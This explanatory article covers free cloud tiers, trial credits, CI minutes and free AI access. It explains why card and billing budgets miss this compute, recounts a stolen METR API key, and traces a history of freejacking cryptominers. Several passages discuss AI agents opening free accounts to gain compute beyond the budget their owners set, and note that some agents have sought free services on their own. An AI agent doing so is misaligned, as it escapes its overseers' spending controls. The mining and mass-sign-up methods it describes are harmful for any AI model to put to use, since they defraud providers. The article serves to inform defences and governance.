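# Free cloud tiers, trial credits and promotional compute: how much can be had without spending money, and why budgets miss it

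## What is free compute, and who pays for it?

Free compute is computing power, or the use of an AI model, that a provider doesn't charge for. It comes mostly from cloud companies, which rent out machines in their data centres by the hour or second, and from companies that host software projects or sell AI models. Google, Microsoft and Amazon (through its cloud arm, AWS) all give some away, as do GitHub and GitLab, where programmers store and test code. The amount per account is usually small, but almost anyone can open an account.

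Free compute comes in five main kinds: standing free tiers, trial credits, promotional credits, free minutes on software-build services, and free access to AI models. They differ in what the user has to provide and in whether the account stops or starts charging when the allowance runs out.

### The five kinds

A standing free tier is an allowance that a provider gives every account, usually renewed each month. Google offers one very small virtual machine (a slice of a physical computer that behaves like a whole one) for the full month, plus quotas on more than twenty other products. The offer has no end date, though Google may change it with 30 days' notice. It excludes graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. Users need a billing account, and newcomers must supply a card to open one. Google bills paid accounts at ordinary rates for any use above the monthly limit. Microsoft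 offers more than 55 services free for good and a second group, which includes a small virtual machine, free for 12 months, according to its *Azure free account FAQ*. After that, if the customer has moved to pay-as-you-go pricing, the services in the second group keep running and Microsoft bills for them, so a forgotten server can start to incur charges.

A trial credit is a one-time sum that a new account can spend on the provider's services within a fixed period. The offers from Google, Microsoft and AWS look similar, except that the companies ask for different things at sign-up.

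| Provider | Credit | What the user supplies | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $300 for 90 days | A card or other payment method, with a temporary hold of up to $1 | The account closes and its machines stop; Google deletes them after a 30-day grace period |
| Microsoft | $200 for 30 days | A phone number, a non-prepaid card and a Microsoft or GitHub login, with a possible $1 hold | Microsoft shuts the services down; the user has 30 days to get them back by moving to pay-as-you-go |
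| AWS | $100 at sign-up and up to $100 more for completing set tasks, for 6 months | For most new customers, no payment method | AWS suspends the account and erases it after another 90 days |

Amazon, Google and Microsoft don't bill a trial account that runs out of credit unless its owner has upgraded. The card serves mainly to verify who is signing up. Microsoft uses it, with the phone number, to check that account holders are "real people and not bots". AWS no longer requires a card from most new customers, and has begun letting a limited number of customers sign up with an existing Google or GitHub login. After an upgrade at any of the three, unspent credit carries over for a while (AWS gives its lifetime as both 6 and 12 months), and the customer pays for anything beyond it. Google doesn't let trial accounts use GPUs, get higher quotas or mine cryptocurrency.

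Promotional credits are larger sums that providers grant to startups, researchers, students or partners who apply and make a case for support. AWS will not apply credits from Activate, one of its schemes, to an account on its free plan. The holder must first move to the paid plan, where AWS bills any use beyond the balance. With teaching grants, the risk is that students confuse the grant with the provider's ordinary free trial. Google once warned university staff that students might see invitations to the trial, sign up with their own credit cards and end up paying.

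The fourth kind comes from continuous integration (CI) services. Under CI, programmers frequently add their changes to a shared store of code, called a repository, and a service builds and tests the program each time so that errors show up early. GitHub's *Continuous integration* describes how this works on GitHub Actions, its CI service. When a change arrives or a timer goes off, GitHub starts a machine, usually a new virtual machine for each job. The machine copies the repository, installs the software the job needs and runs a list of commands. GitHub then shows the result beside the proposed change. The project's owner writes the commands, and the machine will run more or less anything, so a CI service in effect lends out general-purpose computers for short sessions.

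Providers give away this machine time in CI minutes. GitHub states that its free plan includes 2,000 a month for private repositories. Once those are used up, GitHub blocks further use if the account has no payment method on file; otherwise it bills for the excess, up to any budget the owner has set. According to GitHub's *Supported runners and hardware resources*, standard machines are "free and unlimited" for public repositories, whose code anyone can read, and the usual Linux machine for these has four processors and 16 GB of memory.

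GitLab gives free accounts 400 compute minutes a month, but the rate at which jobs use them depends on the type of machine and project. According to GitLab's *Compute minutes*, a job's usage is its duration in minutes multiplied by a cost factor. An hour on a medium Linux machine, which has a factor of 2, uses 120 minutes. Public projects in GitLab's open-source programme have a factor of 0.5, and public copies of those projects have a factor of 0.008, so a job on one of these copies can run for 125 minutes and use only one minute of the allowance. GitLab's *Identity verification* says that all new users must provide an email address, those rated medium-risk a phone number, and those rated high-risk a credit card. GitLab checks the card with a one-dollar authorisation but doesn't charge it, according to *Handling compute minutes and Storage*, its guide for support staff.

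Free access to AI models comes through chat assistants, coding tools and programming interfaces, which let a developer's own software send requests to a model. AWS's *Start using Amazon Quick for free in minutes* (2026) announced a free plan for an AI assistant that requires only a personal email address or an existing Google, Apple, GitHub or Amazon login to sign up. In August 2026, the free plan of GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, allowed 2,000 code completions and 50 chat requests a month, according to a price tracker, ChangeRadar's *GitHub Copilot*. Google has a free tier for the programming interface to its Gemini models, separate from the $300 trial credit, which cannot pay for that interface. Most such allowances renew, so a user who hits the limit can wait for the next period or start paying.

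These categories are starting to overlap. In October 2026 GitHub released a tool that runs AI coding agents, programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps, on its CI machines. Rojas (2026) reported in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that the tool is also available on the free plan. GitHub's automated code review already uses both an AI allowance and CI minutes, and the minutes are free on public repositories.

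### Why providers give it away

Providers give compute away mainly to win customers. *Free trial abuse*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, calls free trials an effective way to acquire them. When AWS (2025) raised its offer to $200, it named software developers, students and early entrepreneurs among the people it hoped would learn its services and build first versions of their products. Companies are not the most reliable sources on their own motives, but the design of the trials fits this account. By the time the credit runs out, the customer has something running on the provider's machines, and paying is the easiest way to keep it running.

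Supporting open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change, is a separate motive, at least for code hosts. GitHub (2024) doubled the processors and memory of its free machines for public projects and said that open-source maintainers had used more than 7 billion build minutes in the previous year. GitHub (2025) put public projects' free use in 2025 at 11.5 billion minutes. The hosts also benefit, since companies will want accounts on a site where most open-source work happens. Teaching grants probably work in a similar way, because students who learn on one company's cloud may ask for it at work.

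Paying customers fund most free compute, or investors do when a young company is spending to grow. When GitHub explained a price change in December 2025, it said that customers who ran CI jobs on their own hardware had been using its coordinating services for free, and that the prices of the machines it rents out had largely covered the cost. GitHub planned to charge the customers using their own hardware $0.002 a minute, but postponed the charge after they objected.

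An extra user of ordinary software adds almost nothing to a company's costs because the program is already written, so the company can tolerate many people who never pay. AI companies can't, because they must produce every answer afresh and pay for it each time, as Singh (2026) points out in *AI companies must watch out for freeloaders burning tokens for free*. The cost rises with the number of tokens, the units of text that companies use to meter and price language model use, and two people on the same plan can use very different amounts. Some companies have responded by charging for use. Lovable, for example, which makes software from written descriptions, bills customers by the token once they exceed their free allowance.

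Singh is an executive at Stripe, which sells fraud detection to these companies, so the article's other main claim warrants some caution. That claim is a Stripe finding that links more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies to multi-account abuse, in which one actor opens many accounts to collect an allowance meant for one customer. The point about costs doesn't depend on that number, and it also applies to free cloud machines and CI minutes, which use electricity and hardware every time they run.

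### How mining turns processor time into money

A cryptocurrency is digital money whose users keep a shared record of payments without a bank. In currencies such as Bitcoin and Monero, computers compete to add the next batch of payments to the record. To win, a computer must find a number that gives a result below a set threshold when a fixed formula scrambles it with the batch. The practical way to find one is to guess billions of times. Checking a winning guess has to be quick because the participants don't trust one another, and quick checking was a design requirement for RandomX, the formula that Monero uses. The winner receives new coins. If a machine makes *h* guesses a second, all miners together make *H*, and the currency pays out *R* coins a day, then the machine earns on average *R* × *h*/*H* coins a day. A small machine could wait years for a win, so miners join pools, which share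 the rewards in proportion to the work each member does.

An ordinary computer's share of Bitcoin mining rewards is close to nothing, because manufacturers build chips that do only this job and do it far faster. RandomX is an attempt to remove that advantage. Each guess involves running randomly generated programs, which suits flexible, general-purpose processors, as Trail of Bits' *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019) explained. It also uses a lot of memory. Teuwen, Heitman and Grémy (2019) assessed the design for the security company Quarkslab and found only minor inconsistencies. Nearly any processor can therefore earn a little Monero, including one in a free virtual machine or a CI service. Mining needs no customers and hardly any network traffic, and a miner in a pool loses very little when a session ends abruptly. Miners who pay for electricity stop when the coins no longer cover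 the bill, but someone using free accounts has no such bill, so even a tiny yield is worth having if opening the accounts takes little effort. Using free tiers or trials to mine cryptocurrency or otherwise make money, usually through many accounts, is called freejacking.

### Three values for the same machine

An hour on a free machine has at least three different values, and they can be far apart.

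List-price value, the easiest to work out, is what the free compute would have cost at the provider's published price. GitHub charges $0.006 a minute for a two-processor Linux machine, so 2,000 free minutes are worth $12 a month. But the figure changes whenever the provider changes its prices. GitHub valued the 11.5 billion free minutes of 2025 at about $184 million, or 1.6 cents each, presumably at the prices of the time. On January 1, 2026, it cut prices by up to 39%. If the full cut applied to every minute, the same minutes would be worth about $112 million.

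The cost to the provider includes electricity, wear on the hardware, staff time, and the income from any paying customer who would otherwise have had the machine. Providers seldom publish it. It may be little more than the electricity for a processor that would have stood idle overnight, but it can be close to the full price for a GPU with a queue of buyers. GitHub's $184 million therefore does not measure what GitHub lost.

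Worth to the taker is what the person using the machine earns from it, or would have been willing to pay for it. For a miner, this is the market price of the coins, which is normally below the machine's list price. If an hour's coins sold for more than an hour's rent, miners would rent many more machines, *H* would rise, and each miner's share would shrink until the profit was gone. A startup that would have bought the machine time anyway gets nearly the full list price in value, as does someone who resells free AI tokens or uses them in place of tokens they would have bought. A dollar figure for abused free compute means little unless we know which of these values it measures.

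### Stolen access and unpaid bills

A user abuses a free offer by getting around its eligibility limits, not by using the whole allowance. Google, Microsoft and AWS, for example, all restrict trial credits to people who have not had them before.

Theft of access is a separate problem, in which an intruder uses a paying customer's stolen password or key to run machines or AI models on that customer's account. The charges are real, and the customer and the provider have to settle who pays them. Another problem is unpaid bills, where a user exceeds the free allowance on an account that can be billed and the provider is never paid. Stripe describes prepaid, virtual and nearly empty cards that pass the check at sign-up and then fail when billing begins.

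The same people often do more than one of these things. Stripe treats failing cards and repeated sign-ups as patterns of a single problem, which makes sense, since someone with many throwaway accounts has little reason to stop when the free allowance runs out. But while a spending limit may catch stolen access and unpaid bills, because both put charges on an account, it can't catch free compute, which produces no charge.

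## Why does a spending limit miss free compute?

A budget limits the money that a person, team or AI agent may spend. A firm can enforce one through a payment card or a cloud billing account. A card limit misses free compute because the provider never asks for payment. Many billing controls miss it because the provider subtracts the free part before comparing the total with the budget.

### At the payment card

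When someone pays by card, the seller sends the card's issuer a request for approval. Stripe issues cards for businesses, and its *Issuing authorizations* describes how it handles these requests. Stripe first checks that the card is active and has enough money behind it, and that the purchase fits the owner's spending controls. If the owner has set up software to approve or decline purchases, Stripe then sends it the request and waits up to two seconds for an answer.

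Cards for AI agents work the same way. According to Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, each request includes the business's name, the amount and any labels the owner attached to the card, such as the order the agent is working on. The owner can cap a single payment or a month's total, or restrict the card to certain kinds of business, so that a travel-booking agent can pay only airlines and hotels. Mercury, a financial technology company, offers a similar card. Its *Agent cards* says that a person sets a daily, weekly or monthly limit that the agent can't raise, and that Mercury records the amount, merchant and date of each transaction.

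All of this depends on the card issuer receiving a request. If sign-up needs no card, as for most new AWS customers, the issuer receives nothing. Providers that do require a card mostly just check that it is real. Google places a temporary hold of between zero and one dollar, and GitLab's card check is for one dollar. Another standard request, called a card verification, is for no money, and Stripe gives a free-trial sign-up as an example of its use. Stripe approves these verifications by default if they pass basic security checks, and the card's owner has to contact support to see them. So an agent could open a free account with the firm's card and leave no trace in the records the firm normally checks.

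A one-dollar hold is easier to spot, since it arrives as an ordinary request with the merchant's name on it. It counts towards the card's limit until the provider releases it. An attentive owner might notice it, or might already have blocked that type of merchant, but a $50 limit will let it through.

Agents can now also open accounts without filling in a sign-up form. In April 2026 Cloudflare, which runs websites and software for other companies, launched a system with Stripe that lets an agent do this on a user's behalf. Stripe vouches for the user's identity, Cloudflare creates an account if the user has none, and the agent receives a key to it (Cloudflare, 2026). When the agent picks a paid service, Stripe sends the provider a payment credential instead of the card number. By default, the agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider.

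Free plans don't involve that step. Users of the system, Stripe Projects, need a payment method only before they take a paid plan, according to Stripe's *projects billing*. OpenRouter, which sells access to more than 300 AI models, offers a free plan there that requires no payment method, according to its *stripe projects*. An agent on that plan can use AI models all month without spending any of the $100.

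### Inside the provider's ledger

The provider meters the account like any other. It multiplies the amount of use by the price, subtracts any credits and bills what is left. In Google Cloud's sample report for trial customers, one line shows $120.40 for a cluster of machines, a credit of $120.40 and a subtotal of $0.00. The report's three lines add up to about $210 of use and no charge. A budget catches this use only if it counts cost before credits, and the large clouds differ on whether theirs do.

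Google's ordinary budgets send alerts but don't stop usage. According to Google Cloud's *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts*, a new budget counts costs after all discounts and credits, including the credits that cover free-tier use. If credits keep the total below the alert threshold, Google sends no alert. The owner can deselect every type of saving to make the budget count costs before discounts and credits.

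AWS has the same default. According to its technical reference, a cost budget includes credits unless the owner changes the setting. Including credits means subtracting them from the total. In a guide for startups, AWS advises leaving the credits option unticked, because "otherwise you won't track the costs if paying with credits".

According to Microsoft's *Understand Cost Management data*, the company's cost-tracking tool shows costs before credits, so a trial customer's use does appear. Microsoft subtracts the credits when it produces the invoice. But the tool leaves out free-tier resources, because Microsoft doesn't bill for them. It also doesn't support sponsorship subscriptions, one way Microsoft gives out promotional credit.

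A newer Google control, the spend cap, comes closest to limiting free compute. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, it estimates costs at list price, ignores credits, and pauses the service once the total passes the limit. Each cap covers one service in one project, and only four services qualify: two that provide AI models and two that run customers' code on demand. Ordinary virtual machines don't qualify. For some services, which Google doesn't name, the cap uses actual costs after savings, so anyone relying on it to limit the use of credits would need to check which costs it counts.

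Even a budget with the right setting covers only the account it belongs to. Google warns that an organisation-wide budget leaves out any project that a different billing account pays for. If an agent opens its own account at another provider, that account starts with no budget.

Some free accounts don't let users set a lower spending limit, and some don't let them set budget alerts. A Microsoft trial has a spending limit equal to its $200 credit, and the user can remove the limit but not change it, according to Microsoft's *Azure spending limit*. Terra, a biomedical research platform, tells users in *How to set up and use Google Cloud budget alerts* that they can't set alerts while they are on Google's free credits, because Google owns those projects. Users who want alerts are told to upgrade to a paid account.

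### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. A firm gives an agent a card with a $50 limit. The agent spends the $50 on machines at one provider. It also opens a trial account at a second provider and uses up the $300 credit there.

| Where the firm might look | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Card statement | $50 |
| Budget at the first provider | $50 |
| Budget at the second provider, counting after credits | $0 |
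| Budget at the second provider, counting before credits | $300 |
| Total consumption at list price | $350 |

In general, an agent with a budget of *B* and free allowances worth *F*₁, *F*₂ and so on at list price can use compute worth *B* + *F*₁ + *F*₂ + …, but the spending limit controls only *B*. Cutting the budget to zero would still leave $300 of compute. The fourth row of the table would reveal the problem only if someone had set up a budget on the second account, and the firm may not know that account exists.

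The trial has a limit, since the machines stop when the credit runs out, but larger grants of free compute may have no limit that anyone would reach in practice.

### The METR theft

In March 2026 an attacker stole a key belonging to METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. Stolen access normally runs up charges that somebody has to pay, but this key ran up none. METR (2026) published an account of the theft in August.

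A METR researcher had been running AI agents on a personal virtual machine rented from AWS. The machine held a key to the account that METR uses for publicly available models, and its control page was on the public internet behind a Google login. The page was "vibe-coded" (written by an AI from a person's instructions), and a flaw in the code silently switched off the login, so anyone could get in for several days. An attacker got in, asked an agent for the key, and set up a way to get back into the machine. METR suspects that the attacker was looking through newly registered websites for AI projects that might expose such keys.

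The attacker then used the key for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000, or nearly $29,000 a day. The AI developer, which METR doesn't name, had granted the credits for free. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* pointed out that the $600,000 is therefore a commercial value and not a direct loss. METR doesn't estimate the developer's cost of serving the requests or what the attacker gained from them.

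Nobody noticed because METR's staff were used to heavy token use in their evaluations and to strange errors, including false warnings that METR was sending requests too fast, which are common in large tests of unreleased models. METR's internal dashboard also didn't show every user data on requests the developer had rejected for exceeding its rate limit. Because METR wasn't paying for the tokens, there was "no natural token spend ceiling", and at the time METR had no way to put a spending limit on keys like this one.

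METR eventually recognised that the increase didn't come from an evaluation and traced it to the researcher's machine. It revoked the researcher's access, replaced the machine's credentials, wiped the researcher's laptop and told the developer. An outside security firm, Calif, checked the findings. METR has since tightened its rules on keeping its credentials on outside machines, and now reviews the security of any application a researcher wants to make public. It has also reduced false alarms, set up monitoring for unusual key use, and added spend alerts to keys "where possible", which suggests some keys still can't have them.

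It is hard to know how much of the delay to blame on the credits being free, because an organisation with METR's habits might have overlooked a rise in paid use too, at least for a while. Paying doesn't by itself limit use. Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, reported on a team of three developers in Mexico whose monthly bill rose about 455-fold after someone misused their key for two days. Google didn't let developers set monthly dollar limits on Gemini use until March 16, 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* (2026). But the developers in Mexico did get a bill, and METR could hardly have overlooked an invoice for $600,000. Free credits don't produce a bill that would alert users to heavy use, so users have to set up their own warning.

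### Controls that cover free compute

The most direct control is a limit on use itself, measured in tokens, machine hours or list-price value. AWS lets customers set a budget in units of use instead of dollars, according to its *Creating a usage budget*. A firm that routes its agents' requests to AI models through its own software can count the tokens there, whoever pays for them. List-price value can combine tokens and machine hours in one number, but a fixed dollar limit allows more machine time whenever a provider cuts its prices.

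Such limits are hard to set for a heavy user. METR would have needed a limit high enough for its largest legitimate evaluation, and a thief could have used everything up to that level. Separate keys for separate projects help, because each key can have a limit and an alert suited to its purpose, and a small project that suddenly uses as much as a large evaluation will stand out.

Alerts also have to arrive in time and reach someone who will act. Microsoft's cost data typically takes 8 to 24 hours to appear. At the rate of the METR theft, a day's delay would have cost another $29,000 in credits. Google Cloud said it introduced spend caps partly because traditional cost tools typically alert managers but don't enforce a cap.

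None of this helps with accounts that the firm doesn't know about, so the firm also needs an inventory. Stripe Projects can produce a partial one, covering only the accounts linked through it. In Stripe's example, the status command lists each linked provider and its plan, including free plans. A list of costs would be less useful, since a free plan presumably appears in it as zero. Most providers require at least an email address or an existing login, so a firm could look for other accounts by searching the agent's mailbox for sign-up confirmations. It could also search the agent's files for keys.

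Controlling where an agent may register is probably easier. The firm can block sign-up pages, keep the agent away from any email account or login that would let it register, or require a person to approve each new account. This matters more for agents than for ordinary software, since some agents have looked for free services themselves. A fixed catalogue of providers, like the one in Stripe Projects, narrows the choice, but the agent can still get free compute because the catalogue includes free plans. Those plans may have hard limits. The database company Prisma, for example, allows 200,000 operations per billing cycle on its free plan and doesn't let users go over. Such a limit caps only what an agent can get from one account, so the firm still has to control how many accounts the agent opens.

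Blocking sites gets in the way of useful work. A programming agent may need to read a cloud company's documentation or test software on its free tier, and a firm might reasonably want it to use free services where the terms allow. In that case, approving and recording particular accounts makes more sense than banning all registration.

### Is a budget supposed to do this?

One objection is that a budget is meant to protect whoever pays, not to be the only limit on an agent. Mercury promises that its controls "cap your maximum exposure" to the limits on the cards, and a free account doesn't break that promise. Stripe also addresses risks other than spending. Alongside spending limits, it offers separate credentials for test and live systems, so that an agent that behaves unexpectedly can't reach the live ones.

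A card limit that ignores free compute seems to be working properly, because it would be odd to expect a card issuer to track machine hours at a company that never charged the card.

The objection is weaker for billing accounts, where a budget that subtracts credits before counting spending can fail the payer too. Suppose a startup uses $2,000 of compute a month, all covered by promotional credit, and has a $500 budget with the default setting at Google or AWS. It gets no alert until the credit runs out and real charges begin, by which time it depends on a service that costs four times its budget. The startup would do better to track the credit like cash. The theft of METR's free credits also led to real costs, in staff time and outside help.

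The objection doesn't help if a firm treats the budget as a measure of how much an agent can do. An agent with $50 can't run many machines or send many requests to AI models if it has to pay for everything. Once it can open free accounts, the firm needs a separate limit on compute.

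## How did free cloud accounts become a way to mine cryptocurrency?

In 2014 Ragan and Salazar, two consultants at the security firm Bishop Fox, built a botnet from free trial accounts at cloud companies. A botnet is a network of computers under one person's control, usually other people's machines infected with malicious software. Theirs cost nothing to build, as they explained in *CloudBots* (2014), a talk at the Black Hat security conference. They built it as a warning to providers, though they admitted that it broke some terms of service.

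Their software registered the accounts automatically by making up email addresses, receiving the confirmation messages and opening the links in them. *CloudBot* (Peters, 2014) reported that the pair collected 1,000 accounts this way, at startups, other small companies and resellers of bigger clouds. According to Softpedia's *Cloud Botnets Used for Mining Crypto Currency*, they used the machines to mine Litecoin, an alternative to Bitcoin, and estimated that each account could earn 25 cents a day. At that rate, 1,000 accounts would earn $250 a day, or $1,750 a week.

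The $1,750 is a projection, because the whole botnet mined for only a few hours. Ragan and Salazar left some of the miners running for two weeks to see whether the providers would stop them. To keep earning money, the pair would have needed new accounts to replace the trials as they expired, but they could run their script as often as they liked.

Bishop Fox's *CloudBots* (2014), the slides for the talk, reports that 66% of the services surveyed required only a confirmed email address to register. The survey covered 150 services, according to Dark Reading's *Researchers Create Legal Botnet Abusing Free Cloud Service Offers* (2014), which reported on an earlier presentation of the work. Sources disagree on how many services hosted the botnet. Peters gives roughly 150 and Softpedia about 15, so the pair may have surveyed 150 services and automated sign-up at about 15 of them.

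Salazar's explanation was that many of the companies were startups in a hurry to gain users. Amazon already required an email address, a card and a text message. But some smaller companies rented machines from Amazon and let trial users onto them with only an email address. These companies had to pay Amazon for every hour a miner used, so an abused trial cost them money even if the machine would otherwise have been idle.

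### Others were already mining

Ragan and Salazar found that others had had the same idea. Some of the services they tried had temporarily disabled their free trials, and one cited suspected abuse. An audience member at Black Hat wrote in Cloudmark's *Black Hat 2014* (2014) that a couple of services had already closed sign-up to keep miners out.

The year before, in July 2013, someone posted instructions for mining a new currency, Primecoin, on rented servers, along with a discount code for the hosting company DigitalOcean. More than 18,000 people signed up with the code, according to CoinDesk's *Discount code and Primecoin mining enthusiasm cause cloud server overload*. DigitalOcean said it had gained 90 days' worth of growth in two days, and it temporarily stopped customers from creating servers in Amsterdam and New York.

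The Primecoin miners had a discount rather than a free account, but their case shows why mining hurts a host more than ordinary use does. Hosting companies put many virtual machines on one physical computer and count on most of them doing little at any moment. CoinDesk compared this to a bank that lends out most of its deposits. Miners run their machines at full capacity all the time, so a few thousand of them can demand more computing power than the host has, as in a bank run.

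By 2020, at least one miner was persistently using free cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency. *Heroku Abuse Operations*, a Black Hat talk given that August by two members of Heroku's abuse team, describes how they chased the miner. Heroku, which belongs to Salesforce, hosts web applications, and anyone with an email address could open an account. A new account could run five applications, or up to 100 once its owner added a payment method. The card check was supposed to keep abusers out, but the miner opened accounts in bulk, added fraudulent cards and started 100 identical applications on each account.

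The first applications seem to have been tests. Later ones mined Monero and used all the processor time they could get, which affected other Heroku customers. Each time the team suspended the accounts, the miner came back with new ones and better-hidden software, mostly outside the team's working hours. The team eventually learned to recognise the accounts early, and the miner went away for a while. Later versions of the software checked whether the machine had a GPU. Heroku didn't offer GPUs, so the team concluded that the miner was now using several companies' platforms.

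### The wave of 2020 and 2021

Mining on free accounts grew from a nuisance for some hosts into an industry-wide problem within about a year. In May 2021 The Record's *Crypto-mining gangs are running amok on free cloud computing platforms* described the usual cycle, in which a gang registered accounts, mined until the trial or free credit ran out, and then registered again. It listed ten affected services. Eight offered CI: GitHub, GitLab, Microsoft Azure, Travis CI, LayerCI, CircleCI, CodeShip and SourceHut. The other two were Render, which hosts websites, and Okteto, which hosts clusters of machines for developers. Cryptocurrency forums also carried tutorials on mining with Oracle's free cloud trial.

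Rising coin prices are the usual explanation. LayerCI, a small CI company, pointed out that the total market value of cryptocurrencies rose from $190 billion in January 2020 to $2 trillion in April 2021. When a coin's price jumps, every machine mining it earns more dollars until new miners join and reduce each machine's share of the coins. They need time to find machines, and free accounts were among the quickest to get.

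Prices can't be the whole explanation, since the miner at Heroku was operating before August 2020, before most of the rise. Another reason is that older methods were failing. Criminals had been hiding miners in web pages to use visitors' computers, until changes to the main currencies made mining too demanding for a browser. *Robbery on DevOps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) argued that free CI services then replaced browsers because they had plenty of computing power and weak protection. The Record also reported that some gangs had switched from breaking into badly maintained servers to using free tiers.

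LayerCI examined two of the miners that were using its own and other companies' machines. The first had a public GitHub repository that looked like an ordinary web project. A timer on GitHub Actions made a small change to it every hour, 717 times in one month, and each change prompted four other CI services to run supposed tests that mined a minor cryptocurrency called WebDollar. At WebDollar's peak price in April 2021, the repository earned about $77 a month. If every change started one job on each of the four services, that is less than three cents a job.

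The other miner opened a Monero mining page in an automated web browser on Shippable, a CI service. Developers often run browsers on CI machines to test websites, so this looked fairly normal. Each copy earned about $2.50 a month. The miner's owner appeared to live in Vietnam, where LayerCI estimated that 60 copies, earning $150 a month, would match a full-time wage.

SourceHut, a small host for open-source projects, was less able to absorb the cost, and its CI service was already its most expensive. In *builds.sr.ht migration*, the company told users that miners were submitting huge numbers of jobs from dozens of accounts, frequently registering new ones and deliberately evading its abuse detection. Normal users had to wait in long queues. In April 2021 SourceHut's founder, DeVault, announced that the CI service would require a paid account from May 1, which affected about half of its users.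 By mid-June payment was mandatory for everyone, though people who couldn't afford it could ask for help, according to *What's cooking June 2021* (2021). SourceHut had 23,228 users at the time.

DeVault blamed cryptocurrency for creating a new kind of abuse. CI services previously had to worry about things like spam, which a host can stop by blocking outgoing email. Mining made processor time itself worth stealing, and a CI service has to provide processor time. People could already profit from free machines in other ways, and Heroku's team was also fighting people who used its service to steal passwords and card numbers. Unlike those schemes, mining requires no victims, only a machine and a mining pool.

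According to DeVault, companies had set up informal groups to share what they knew and had wasted thousands of hours of engineering time. He thought the miners were winning. DeVault plainly detests cryptocurrency, and a company about to start charging has a reason to blame someone else, but other providers gave much the same account. GitLab's *Preventing Crypto Mining abuse on SaaS* (2021) reported a "massive uptick" in the abuse of free minutes, which raised costs, occasionally slowed the service, and kept staff working around the clock. On May 17, 2021, GitLab began requiring a card from new users of its free minutes. Docker, which makes tools for packaging software, changed its free build service in June because of miners, according to Slashdot's *Cryptocurrency Miners Force Changes to Free Tiers at Docker* (2021).

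Mining's role is less clear in the case of Travis CI, which had long given open-source projects free builds and in November 2020 put them on a limited number of credits. In *The new pricing model for travis-ci.com* (2020), the company blamed "significant abuse" by miners and others who were tying up its queues. But a timeline in *Travis CI's new pricing plan threw a wrench in my open source*, by Geerling, a long-time user, suggests other causes as well. Idera bought Travis CI in January 2019, and a month later Travis CI laid off a significant part of its engineering staff. In October 2020 it cut the capacity for open-source builds, and the backlog grew to days. Miners probably made the queues worse, but Travis CI may have had commercial reasons to end a generous offer anyway.

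Some miners were also willing to pay a little. An engineer at CodeShip told The Record that some paid the company's small fees and then mined at maximum capacity, because this was much cheaper than renting machines from AWS. A low flat fee is open to the same abuse as a free tier if it doesn't cover the cost of the machine time it includes.

### Counting the miners

Providers rarely publish figures on abuse, so Li and colleagues looked for public traces of mining. A miner can disguise nearly everything about a job, but the software still needs the address of a mining pool and a wallet address, the cryptocurrency equivalent of an account number, to receive the coins. The researchers searched GitHub repositories and the log files of CI services for these addresses and traced them back to the jobs.

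The researchers found 1,974 cases of mining, which they grouped into 30 campaigns involving 12 currencies. Monero was the most popular and earned the most. The cases ran from 2014 to 2021 and came from 865 repositories and 607 GitHub accounts, but the coins went to only 104 wallets. There were about six accounts per wallet, as one would expect if the same people were opening many accounts.

The longest-running mining operation lasted 33 months. Each CI machine runs for only a limited time, so the operation must have been a series of jobs. The study's poster shows how a miner can keep such a series going. When one job ends, the service sends its usual notification of the result, which triggers the next job.

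The study's abstract mentions 11 mainstream CI platforms, while the poster counts 23 "victimized" ones. The poster doesn't explain the difference, but the most likely reason is that its count includes smaller services. Both documents give the same number of cases.

Li and colleagues put the miners' revenue at over $20,000 a month. Spread evenly over the 30 campaigns, that would be less than $700 a month each, although some campaigns surely earned far more than others and they didn't all run at once. This is only what the miners received, so the list-price value of the machines must have been a good deal higher.

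Both the number of cases and the revenue are probably too low. The method works only where the pool or wallet address appears in a public repository or a readable log. A miner who encrypted the software, as the one at Heroku did, could escape it. So could anyone who used a private repository. The study therefore gives a minimum for the years up to 2021, and it can't tell us what share of all free CI minutes went to mining. (It also proposed a defence, which slows mining jobs until they no longer pay.)

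In 2022, the security company Trend Micro looked at GitHub Actions alone. Its *Unpacking Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency Miners That Abuse GitHub Actions and Azure Virtual Machines* reported over a thousand repositories and more than 550 code samples that were mining on GitHub's free machines. Li and colleagues had found 865 repositories across all CI services, but the two teams searched in different ways, so the higher count doesn't show that mining had grown. Trend Micro also found several GitHub users with the same wallet, who were either one person or a group working together. GitHub had already disabled many of the miners.

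Some of these miners were not very skilled. One set up 60 jobs to run at the same time but limited the number to 50, apparently by mistake. Another had saved the same instructions in several places, as if unsure where GitHub would look for them. DeVault had warned people not to assume the miners were amateurs running other people's scripts. Both can be true, since a skilled person needs to work out a method only once for others to copy it. After Heroku's team suspended one set of accounts, several people would sometimes return with variations on the same method, which they seemed to have learned from a shared forum or video.

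PurpleUrchin, a professional freejacking operation run by a South African group, made heavy use of free trials, according to Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*.

### Mining through an online course

In 2023 a miner used free courses from the online education company Coursera to get into Vertex AI, Google's service for building and running AI models. The courses gave students access to the service at no charge. Clark (2023) described the campaign in *Google's Vertex AI Platform Gets Freejacked*, written for the security company Sysdig, whose researchers had discovered it. The miner automatically created fake accounts and started dozens of machines on each, across several of Google's regions, to mine Dero, a currency that, like Monero, makes payments hard to trace.

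Clark thought the miner had chosen these machines for their GPUs, which he estimated would mine about six times as fast as a similar ordinary processor. But the miner's script requested a machine with six processors and 12 GB of memory and didn't request a GPU, although the machine's software was built to use one. Clark estimated that each machine earned a dollar or two before the free access ran out, so an account with 36 machines would have earned between $36 and $72. Sysdig believed the miner was in Indonesia, and Clark, like LayerCI, pointed to the local cost of living to explain why such small earnings were worth the trouble.

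The Vertex AI case also shows that a provider's restrictions on its own trial may not be enough. Google can check everyone who applies for its $300 credit, but a partner that gives access to the same machines may check much less carefully, or not at all.

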